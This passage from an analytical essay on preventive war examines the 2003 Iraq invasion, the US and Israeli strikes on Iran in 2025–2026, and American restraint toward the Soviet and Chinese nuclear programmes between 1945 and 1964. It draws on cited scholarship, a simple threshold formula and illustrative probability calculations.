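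Debs and Monteiro answer that American officials were unsure whether Saddam was arming and could not count on catching him in time if he tried later. The intelligence gives each side some support. The agencies were confident that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, as Lake would expect, but divided about the nuclear programme, which mattered most.

The two also claim that misperceptions were not really causes of the war because they were not necessary for it. This is the weakest part of their answer. They show that a rational government could have attacked Iraq with the information available, but this doesn't show that the Bush administration reasoned that way. They accept that the administration demanded exceptionally strong evidence that Iraq had no weapons. The inspectors were improving the chance of detection every week, which in the model should have made war less attractive.

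The model also doesn't easily explain the occupation. A post in Washington Monthly asks how bombing a few nuclear sites could have been too costly if invading Iraq and occupying it for nearly a decade was not. One possible answer is that bombing a secret programme requires knowing where it is, whereas removing the government would stop the programme wherever it was. That would explain the invasion, but not the plan to make Iraq a democracy, which the post says existed from the start.

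### Why Saddam could not prove his innocence

Saddam secretly destroyed most of his weapons in 1991. When his son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq had to admit much of what it had hidden. Iraq said the weapons were gone, but the UN could not check this, and the admission made inspectors trust Iraq less. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a trap in which further revelations made the UN less likely to lift sanctions, while further denials also kept them in place.

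Saddam also had trouble controlling his own officials. In August 1995 he ordered them to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by the same researcher. An outsider could not easily tell a frightened official from one who was concealing a weapon.

Even real cooperation raised new questions. When Iraq gave Blix the names of people who had helped to destroy weapons in 1991, he reasoned that it must also have records of how much they had destroyed. Iraq also offered to measure the anthrax it had dumped at one site, but Blix replied that he would still need to know how much it had made.

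Suppose a government is at first 80 per cent sure that Iraq has a secret programme, and believes that three months of inspections would have an even chance of finding it. If inspectors find nothing, the government should lower its estimate to 67 per cent. If each round of inspections is an independent search, it would take seven rounds, or nearly two years, to bring the estimate below 5 per cent. If the government thinks Iraq is so good at hiding that each round has only a 10 per cent chance of success, it would take 42 rounds, or more than ten years. An innocent state can do little about the suspicion that it is good at hiding things, because that suspicion makes each empty search weaker evidence of innocence.

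Iran gave Saddam another reason to be vague. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and he believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian offensives. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iran was also his main reason for wanting such weapons again. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weakness through inspections than about how the United States would respond if he kept the inspectors out.

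This probably explains his behaviour in the 1990s better than his behaviour in 2003. By then he had let the inspectors back in and was destroying missiles, which would have made it harder to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, later called the admission of inspectors a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). Someone could have inferred this before the war, although Duelfer himself had expected to find more.

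Saddam could not have proved that he would stay harmless, either. Even a perfect inspection would have shown only what Iraq had on that day, and he did hope to rearm. Blix answered that monitoring would continue after Iraq had disarmed and would give warning if a programme restarted. Whether this was good enough depended on how long the Security Council would maintain the monitoring, and support for sanctions had been weakening for years.

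### Fear, dominance and domestic politics

Historians still disagree about how much the weapons mattered to Bush. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into a security school and a hegemony school. The first, led by Melvyn Leffler, thinks Bush and his advisers truly feared that terrorists would get a weapon from Iraq. The second thinks they used that fear to justify a war for American dominance or the spread of democracy. Both schools work from the same small set of documents because most records are still secret.

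The security school bases much of its argument on timing. Officials such as Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and his deputy Paul Wolfowitz had favoured American primacy for years, but Bush came to office opposed to nation-building and made no serious move against Saddam until after the attacks of September 2001. Hakan Tunc, another member of this school, adds that removing such a minor rival would not have changed the global balance of power.

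But the timing also fits a desire to display power. Ahsan Butt, of the hegemony school, argues that the September 11 attacks had challenged American authority, and that only winning a war would show other states what would happen if they defied the United States. For this, the target needed to be defiant and easy to beat, and whether it had weapons of mass destruction mattered little. This would explain why the inspectors' reports made so little difference. If Butt is right, Saddam was in much the same position as Carthage, and better proof that he had no such weapons would not have prevented the invasion.

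The administration's haste in March 2003 is probably the best evidence against a purely defensive motive. Waiting a few months would have done little harm compared with a war and could have shown whether the threat existed. The administration had some reasons to hurry, because troops could not stay massed on Iraq's borders indefinitely and Saddam might have stopped cooperating if they left. But these reasons came from the decision to send the troops, not from anything Iraq was doing.

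Domestic politics mattered even on Leffler's account, which includes a wish to avoid blame for another attack among the administration's motives. The public would be furious with a president who ignored a warning that turned out to be true, but he could defend invading a harmless country as caution. Congress may have felt the same pressure. It authorised the war in October 2002, less than a month before elections, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate.

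### What officials expected and what the war cost

In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, said the war might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. He was out of the job by the end of the year. Mitch Daniels, the White House budget director, then estimated the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion. In February 2003 Rumsfeld told American troops that the war might last six days or six weeks, but that he doubted it would last six months. Wolfowitz told Congress in March that Iraq could soon pay for its own reconstruction.

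American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but they stayed until the end of 2011 and went back in 2014 to fight Islamic State, a group that had grown out of the insurgency against them. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria, around thirty times Daniels's forecast. Including care for veterans up to 2050, the total is about $2.9 trillion.

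The project also estimated that violence had directly killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq by March 2023. Most were civilians, and about 4,500 were American troops. These figures leave out people who died because the war had wrecked hospitals or water supplies. A household survey published in the journal PLOS Medicine in 2013 was designed to include them, and it estimated about 405,000 excess deaths by mid-2011, with an uncertainty range of 48,000 to 751,000.

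Errors of this size would have changed the decision even if the intelligence had been right. Suppose invading Iraq was certain to prevent a nuclear attack that would have cost the United States $1 trillion. A $50 billion war would have been worthwhile if the chance of that attack was above 5 per cent, but a $1.8 trillion war would not have been, even if the attack was certain. The $1.8 trillion counts only what the American government spent.

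## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, and in February 2026 they began a much larger war that was still going on in early December. Iraq had no nuclear programme left in 2003, but Iran had an advanced one, which international inspectors visited and measured. Iran had no bomb and was far weaker than its attackers. In 2024 it spent about $8 billion on defence, while Israel spent $33.7 billion and the United States $968 billion (Kelanic 2026, *A security dilemma made worse*).

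### Two campaigns

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. American and Iranian negotiators had held five rounds of talks and were due to meet again two days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. The United States joined the attack, bombing enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and tunnels at Isfahan, and the fighting ended after 12 days. That September, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) predicted that without a diplomatic settlement there would be more preventive strikes, and perhaps a longer and more intense war.

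The longer war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, once more during nuclear talks. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kelanic thinks the American government expected a quick victory, in which either the remaining leaders would give in or the Iranian people would overthrow them. Instead, Iran fired at targets in at least 13 countries and, by attacking merchant ships, stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

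A ceasefire on 8 April paused the main fighting, but the United States soon began a naval blockade of Iran. In June the two governments signed a memorandum. American officials said that under it Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The deal collapsed about three weeks later, and nightly strikes resumed.

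On 1 December President Trump said that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade (Ya Libnan's *Live Updates*, 2026). Talks were still stalled on 7 December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The two sides were exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and Iran was still claiming attacks on ships in the strait.

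### What inspectors and intelligence agencies knew

Nuclear weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. By the agency's yardstick, this was enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). But the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not ordered one.

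These statements are compatible, because Iran was keeping open the option of a bomb without building one. According to *The Second Imposed War* (Zimmt, 2025), Iran could have enriched its stockpile to weapons grade in less than two weeks and was probably only a few months from a basic nuclear weapon. Iran's leaders meant this capability to deter attack and serve as insurance for the regime.

The evidence about Iran's intentions was mixed. Kelanic points out that Iran had arranged its centrifuges in three stages that ended at 60 per cent enrichment, without the last stage needed to reach 90. It also let the IAEA carry out 493 inspections in 2024. But according to Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, American and Israeli intelligence had found Iranian scientists quietly working on computer models, explosives and metallurgy useful for a bomb. By July 2024 the American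 agencies had stopped saying that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Iran also reportedly began to look into a cruder bomb that it could build faster. None of this shows that Iran had decided to build a bomb, but it would have shortened the time Iran needed to build one if it did decide to.

### From "preventive" to "ongoing"

Israel accurately called its February attack "preventive". After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had declared that Israel would no longer wait for threats to emerge, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*. But the White House described the threat from Iran as imminent, which would make the attack preemptive.

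The facts did not fit that description well. Trump had said that Iran would "soon" have missiles able to reach the United States, but his own director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress in March that Iran could begin to develop such missiles before 2035 if it tried. Trump had also said that the June 2025 strikes "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but on 1 April 2026 he said that Iran had been "right at the doorstep" of a weapon. JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) presents the two claims together.

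On 2 March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, offered a different argument. He said that Israel was going to attack Iran anyway, that Iran would then hit American forces, and that the United States struck first because "we were not going to sit there and absorb a blow". This is an argument for preemption, but the attack to be preempted was Iran's response to a war that the United States was helping to start. Trump contradicted him within hours, and Rubio later withdrew the suggestion that Israel had forced the decision.

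The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich rejected the argument in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. It depends on two uncertain predictions, that Israel would attack and that Iran would then retaliate against the United States. More seriously, a state cannot claim self-defence against the response to an attack it is taking part in. It must first stop taking part and use whatever influence it has to prevent the attack. The United States and Israel had planned the operation together for months, and the United States is Israel's main arms supplier.

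Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, made the broadest claim in a letter of 10 March. He wrote that the strikes were part of an "ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran, a claim the government had also made in June 2025. If two states are already at war, neither has to show that the other is about to attack, so the probability and nearness of the threat no longer matter. Israel took a similar position about its own conflict with Iran.

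D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, rejects the American version because whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact, and the United States and Iran were not fighting before 28 February. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen think Israel's version is also shaky, since ceasefires in 2024 and 2025 had ended or greatly reduced the fighting with Iran and its allies.

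The remaining defence is anticipatory self-defence. Under the traditional test, the need to act must be so immediate that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. Some governments use a looser test, which allows an attack at the last opportunity to stop a threat. Lawyers disagreed about whether the strikes of June 2025 passed the looser test. Shany and Cohen argue that the legal case was weaker in February 2026 because the first campaign had set the nuclear programme back and made the danger less imminent. D'Alessandra found no public evidence that Iran had been about to attack and concluded that the American war was unlawful.

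The shifting justifications make it unlikely that fear of an Iranian bomb was the only motive, though that fear may have been sincere. Millions of Iranians had joined protests in January 2026, and many in Washington and Israel thought a little more pressure would bring down the government. If that belief influenced the decision, Iran's weakness helped bring on the attack, as Carthage's may have done.

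### What the bombing destroyed

The June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. The Pentagon estimated that it had set the programme back by up to two years, and Gabbard testified in March 2026 that Iran had neither rebuilt the plants nor resumed enrichment. But Brewer writes that the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

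The second campaign seems to have added little. American intelligence sources cited by Kelanic said it did limited new damage to the nuclear programme, because the programme was already in ruins. It did more harm to Iran's armed forces, though officials estimated that about 70 per cent of Iran's missiles and launchers had survived.

### Loss of information as a cost of attack

Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since June 2025. In November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had been unable to keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

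On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing on the 13th, so they never went. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran has a plausible reason for keeping inspectors away, because anything they learn about its sites could help an attacker choose targets. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the requests for access might be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. He said inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents the visits and that Iran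 is stonewalling. Both sides could be right, since a state would keep inspectors out if it feared more bombing or if it were hiding a weapons programme.

In November Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 per cent for propulsion systems. He said this would not necessarily mean building a bomb, and he was not announcing a government decision. Stephen N R points out in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the absence of inspectors to move towards a weapon. But without inspectors, the IAEA could not easily find such evidence.

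An attacker should count this loss of information as part of the cost of acting. Suppose that bombing a programme delays it by two years, after which the state can try to build a bomb in any year. If its rivals catch an attempt, they stop it, and if they miss one, it succeeds. With invented numbers, the chances over ten years are:

| | Chance of an attempt each year | Chance of catching it | Chance of a bomb within ten years |
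|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Attack, inspections continue | 5% | 90% | 4% |
| Attack, inspections end | 5% | 50% | 18% |
| Attack, inspections end, state more determined | 15% | 50% | 46% |

The two-year delay helps only slightly, but the loss of inspections more than triples the danger. If the attacked state is no more determined than before, the attacker is better off only if it can still catch at least 87.5 per cent of attempts. That may be possible, because Israel's spies had penetrated the Iranian programme deeply. The attacker could also keep bombing, which would renew the delay but cost more each time.

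Poor information can lead a government to add new targets, as well as to attack a state that is not arming. In July 2026 Trump promised to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site that the United States and Israel suspected Iran might use for nuclear work (Scripps News, *Trump vows US will strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain 'pretty soon'*, 2026). In late November he again said it would be the target if the United States attacked (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*).

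### Did the attacks buy safety?

In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, the military analyst Michael Eisenstadt (2025) made a cautious case for the first campaign. He called the strikes "a major gamble" but argued that they had upset a dangerous status quo, in which Iran was accumulating enriched uranium, resuming weapons research and greatly expanding its missile force. He accepted that the strikes might strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb. But he thought they might also help those who preferred to stop short of one, because anyone who proposed building a bomb would have to explain how to hide it from Israeli spies and protect it from Israeli aircraft.

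He published this in September 2025, before the second war, and much of his case depended on Israel and the United States turning their military gains into a better nuclear agreement, or using other means to stop Iran from rebuilding. In March 2025, before either campaign, Eisenstadt had already warned that a preventive attack would probably be the start of a long campaign. He was right, and there is still no better agreement. Iran does not appear to have rebuilt its known plants, but nobody outside Iran can be sure about the stockpile.

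Others made a stronger claim after February 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Twelve-Day War, twelve months later*, from June 2026, argues that the two campaigns together severely reduced Iran's ability to develop a nuclear weapon. This is probably true of its ability to enrich uranium on a large scale. But the claim is about capability, and Iran had been highly capable for years without building a bomb.

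Rosemary Kelanic, writing in August 2026, the sixth month of the second war, thinks that Iran was always held back mainly by its own intention not to build a nuclear weapon, and that the attacks weakened this constraint. They killed a leader who had forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds. American intelligence judged his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, to be more open to building one. Iran had also been attacked twice during negotiations, which made it harder to argue in Tehran that concessions would bring safety. She adds that Iran learned from the war how much pressure it could exert by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

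The Pentagon put the second war's direct operating costs at $37.5 billion by July, and the economist Linda Bilmes expects the total to reach $1 trillion, including weapons replacement, veterans' care and interest. At least 18 American service members had died by August. A strike on a girls' school in Minab, apparently by an American missile, killed 175 civilians, mostly children.

Kelanic is more convincing about the second campaign than the first. She gives little weight to the weapons-related research that Brewer describes, and if Iran was preparing to build a bomb quickly, the June 2025 strikes may have prevented that. They were also brief and destroyed the plants. The February war did little further damage to the nuclear programme, cost far more and brought a more hostile leadership to power. No one can know what Iran would have done without either attack, so this comparison of the two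 campaigns is more certain than any judgement about whether the strikes made a bomb less likely in the end.

The size of Iran's response also depended on what the attackers wanted. Brewer observes that Iran responded with restraint in 2024 and 2025, when it thought its enemies' aims were limited, but with much less in 2026, when its government's survival was at stake. A stronger power that judges a weak enemy by its response to smaller attacks may therefore underestimate the damage it would suffer in trying to destroy that enemy.

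### Close to a bomb but without one

Iran's leaders expected their ability to build a bomb to protect them, but it attracted an attack. The threshold formula helps to explain why. Suppose a rival fears a loss of 100 from a state's future nuclear weapons and would lose 10 by carrying out a fully effective strike, so its action threshold is 10 per cent. While the state is many years from a bomb, the rival might put the danger at 3 per cent and wait. When the state is a few months away, the rival might put it at 20 per cent and attack. Once the state has several bombs, it could use them in reply, and the rival might lose 150 by striking. That is more than the loss it fears, so no probability would justify a strike. The state is in most danger just before it gets a bomb, when it alarms its rival most but still has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

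A state in this position can threaten to build a bomb if anyone attacks it, but the attack may destroy the equipment it needs to carry out the threat. The threat also encourages its rival to think that a bomb is coming. The political scientist Tristan Volpe adds that a state very close to a weapon has difficulty convincing others that it will not build one, which is a version of the commitment problem.

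In Brewer's account, Iran's nuclear programme seemed useful in the first months after October 2023. Militias allied with Iran had attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024, and the United States responded cautiously at first, partly because it worried that Iran would expand its enrichment. In April 2024, after Iran and Israel began attacking each other directly, a senior officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could change the country's nuclear policy.

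Then Iran lost most of its other protection. Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and in October 2024 it destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of the equipment for making missile fuel. Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats that autumn, which suggests that they had come to see such threats as dangerous. They secretly continued to improve their ability to build a bomb, but Israeli intelligence noticed, and this became a major reason for the attack in June 2025.

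The case counts against political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's argument that the ability to build a bomb can deter attack if the state can make the nuclear material, the stakes are high for it, and its programme is not unambiguously meant for weapons. Brewer thinks Iran met all three conditions, yet it was attacked. But an earlier statistical study by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with this ability were less likely to be targets in disputes, and one contrary case does not overturn that finding. Iran's programme was also unusually exposed by 2025. A state with stronger conventional forces, or rivals with worse intelligence, might get through the dangerous period.

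Israel spared Iran's main nuclear sites in October 2024, which could mean that the threat of an Iranian bomb still deterred it. Brewer attributes this restraint mostly to pressure from President Biden's administration. Israel struck once Trump had withdrawn that pressure, which supports Brewer's explanation.

Iran may now have a better way to protect itself while it rebuilds. *Two Wars Later, Iran's Nuclear Question Is Still on the Table* (Menton and Tabaar, 2026) suggests that Iran's leaders could decide that their power to disrupt the world economy through the Strait of Hormuz is enough to deter another attack, and quietly restart the nuclear programme.

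## American restraint towards the Soviet and Chinese bombs, 1945–1964

Between 1945 and 1964 two hostile governments built nuclear weapons, and the United States attacked neither, though some of its officials wanted to. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. When China tested its first on 16 October 1964, the United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority, and China had no way to hit an American city. Both enemies were about to gain power suddenly and probably for good. In that situation, the commitment problem should give a declining state a reason to fight.

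### Proposals to use the monopoly

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known advocate of preventive action. In letters and newspaper articles after 1945, he argued that the world was lucky the Americans had built the bomb first. He wanted them to use their monopoly to stop the Soviet Union or anyone else from getting one, since two sides could not use the bomb against each other if only one had it. Russell doubted that a country as democratic and humane as the United States would act on his advice.

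After 1949 he became a leading critic of American policy and tended to deny that he had ever argued for preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, defends him against the charge of inconsistency. His case had depended on the Soviet Union being unable to hit back, and after 1949 it could eventually have destroyed London or New York.

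In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the negotiations failed. According to the study, the Americans could have threatened to destroy one Soviet city after another until Stalin accepted the plan, much as they had just forced Japan to surrender.

Winston Churchill argued for preventive war while he was out of office. The mathematician John von Neumann, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and the air force generals Curtis LeMay and Lauris Norstad also argued for it at times. General Orval Anderson, who commanded the Air War College, regularly lectured in favour of attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The press took little notice until 1950. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured going to war to secure peace, and the government disowned his remarks.

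### What an attack would have involved

The American arsenal was small for most of this period. Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, gives these figures:

| Year | Atomic bombs | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The United States' entire nuclear stockpile in 1949 had less than a third of the explosive power of one hydrogen bomb it tested in 1954.

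From 1946 until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could drop atomic bombs. They were B-29s based in New Mexico and had to move to bases abroad before they could reach Soviet targets. In 1948 it took 39 people nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and the air force could get only two ready each day, so preparing all 50 would have taken 25 days. Longer-range bombers began to arrive in June 1948, but there were few of them and their crews had little experience.

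LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, late that year and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target, and the typical miss over 303 runs was 10,100 feet (about three kilometres), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy it. In a real attack the crews would also have lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about their targets.

Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have marched west. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper which estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Other analyses estimated two months. The British calculated in March 1949 that the Western allies could muster about ten divisions. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe alone and far more at home. Avey accepts that some estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but thinks the allies still could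 not have defended Western Europe.

In May 1949 a committee set up by the American military chiefs reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the war plan that followed, in which the allies expected to lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944. A preventive war to protect Western Europe would therefore probably have begun with its loss. In the threshold formula, the harm from acting (C) was another world war. The share of the threat that bombing alone would remove (e) was well below 1, because a surviving Soviet government could have gone on building its bomb.

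### How much was choice

But American weakness was partly a choice. One question in the Pentagon study is why Truman did not put more money into making bombs after 1945, or keep a larger army in Europe. The government did expand the arsenal after the Berlin crisis of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded the Western-held part of the city, so it could probably have started earlier. Inability largely explains why the United States did not attack in 1948, but it does not explain why the country had not prepared to in the previous three years.

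One reason for the restraint was that officials thought they had more time. The Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA had considered likely. When a threat seems distant, waiting does little harm and keeps the option of acting later. But this explains only part of the restraint because, according to the study, a forecast of ten years instead of five should still have caused some concern.

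The study gives most weight to moral repugnance. Americans blamed whoever started a war, and Pearl Harbor was a recent memory. They objected to striking first, not to atomic bombing as such. Truman had already destroyed two Japanese cities, and in September 1948 he endorsed a policy of being ready to use the bomb if war came. The military historian Gentile adds that American leaders who favoured preventive war were "often cryptic" about it because it violated the ideal of never throwing the first blow. The written record therefore probably understates how many of them favoured it.

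Allies were another obstacle to a preventive attack. Most American bombers needed foreign bases, and Britain expected to be heavily bombed if war came. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman gave reporters the impression that General Douglas MacArthur might be free to use atomic bombs. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, went to Washington within days to seek reassurance. If the possible use of the bomb in an existing war caused this much alarm, the allies would hardly have agreed to an unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union.

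Many officials also trusted deterrence. The diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, and few senior officials expected him to start a war deliberately. Stalin's conduct supported this view. Soviet troops left Iran in May 1946 after Iran appealed to the United Nations, and Stalin stopped pressing his demands on Turkey. When American and British aircraft kept West Berlin supplied during his blockade, he lifted it rather than escalate.

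An ultimatum would probably not have let the United States keep its nuclear monopoly without a war. Stalin feared the bomb and, two weeks after Hiroshima, ordered a crash programme to build his own. He also thought that giving way would invite more pressure, so he became more stubborn in negotiations, a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". Avey thinks Soviet spies had almost certainly told Stalin the outline of American war plans, which would have given him reason to doubt the threat. If he had refused the ultimatum, the United States would have had to back down or start a war that its own planners expected to go badly.

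It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most, because they all favored restraint. The years after 1949 are more revealing because the American arsenal was growing quickly.

### Truman and Eisenhower after the Soviet test

Truman responded to the Soviet bomb by ordering a policy review, known as NSC 68, which he received in April 1950. Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the drafting, thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. Holloway notes that Nitze and his colleagues expected Soviet forces to be able to launch a surprise atomic strike on American territory by 1954 or 1955.

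NSC 68, a policy paper written for President Truman in 1950, rejected preventive war and recommended a rapid military build-up instead. It argued that atomic bombing would not make the Soviet government surrender, that the Soviet army could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. But it did not rule out preemption, and called for the United States to be ready to strike first if a Soviet attack was imminent.

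President Eisenhower was more willing than Truman to think about using the bomb. In February 1953 he told his advisers to consider atomic weapons for Korea, and in March he said the "tabu" surrounding them would have to be destroyed. In his letter that September about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, he asked whether duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start a war at the best moment. In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the military chiefs proposed that the government consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had too many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, head of the army, objected that this went against American principles. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and around the end of the year his government formally rejected the idea.

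The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that worry about a closing window of opportunity was far more common in Washington between 1949 and 1954 than people later remembered. If so, American leaders considered preventive war in those years and chose restraint. By 1954 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, enough to do enormous damage. But the Soviet Union had tested an early type of hydrogen bomb in August 1953. At a summit in 1955, Eisenhower told Soviet leaders that a country using modern weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself". He was also convinced that the Soviet leaders did not want a war that might cost them their hold on power.

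The main practical objection to preventive war had changed from the difficulty of winning to the damage that even the winner would suffer. There may never have been a time when the United States could have won quickly and the Soviet Union was still too weak to do terrible harm, at least to Western Europe.

### Plans for attacking China, 1963–1964

The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president facing the prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. American restraint towards China is harder to explain because China was much weaker. Mao Zedong began his nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, and the Soviet Union withdrew its help a few years later.

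President Kennedy, an adviser recalled, thought a Chinese test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy found the prospect intolerable and wanted to be ready to take "some form of action". Bundy later dismissed this as talk. But Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that officials had done a good deal of planning. They looked at several options:

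- In April 1963 the military chiefs listed blockade, sabotage, an invasion by the Chinese Nationalists (the government on Taiwan), conventional air strikes and the use of one small nuclear weapon.
- On 21 June officials at a White House meeting discussed an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear sites. The official published record omits this, but the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote it in his diary, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).
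- In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.
- In December the chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

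LeMay, one of the generals who had earlier talked of preventive war, signed the covering memo to the April list. The immediate aim was to make China accept a nuclear test ban, and he called using overt military force for that "unrealistic". China might sign under pressure and then break its promise, and an American attack might lead to a wider war. He thought the odds of success would be much better if the Soviet Union helped.

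### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy hoped that the Soviet Union would help stop China's nuclear programme, because the two communist governments had quarrelled bitterly. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin would not discuss it. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike.

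Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, because whoever lacked such weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest". He was still trying to repair relations with China, and even a rumour of such talks would have damaged his standing with other communists. Kennedy had considered offering to drop a planned NATO missile force that would have given West Germany a say in nuclear decisions, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

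### Why the United States let China test

In 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. Because American forces could devastate China and China could not retaliate in kind, he thought its leaders were very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless they were under serious attack. He expected the bomb to serve mainly for prestige and to deter an attack on Chinese territory. He recommended that the United States reassure China's neighbours and be able to defend them without nuclear weapons.

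In April 1964, Johnson (1964) estimated in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* that an attack would put the known sites out of operation for "perhaps four to five years" at best. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. Keeping China without a bomb for 20 years would have taken four or five successful attacks, and China had every reason to hide its plants underground and improve its air defences. A more lasting solution would have meant destroying laboratories, which photographs could not identify, and probably killing the scientists. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

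He saw some advantages in an attack, which would remove India's immediate reason to build its own bomb and perhaps keep Japan from building one. But he concluded that the Chinese threat did not justify great political damage or high military risks. In terms of the threshold formula, he was arguing that the loss (L) was moderate, the share of the threat removed (e) was low and the cost (C) was high.

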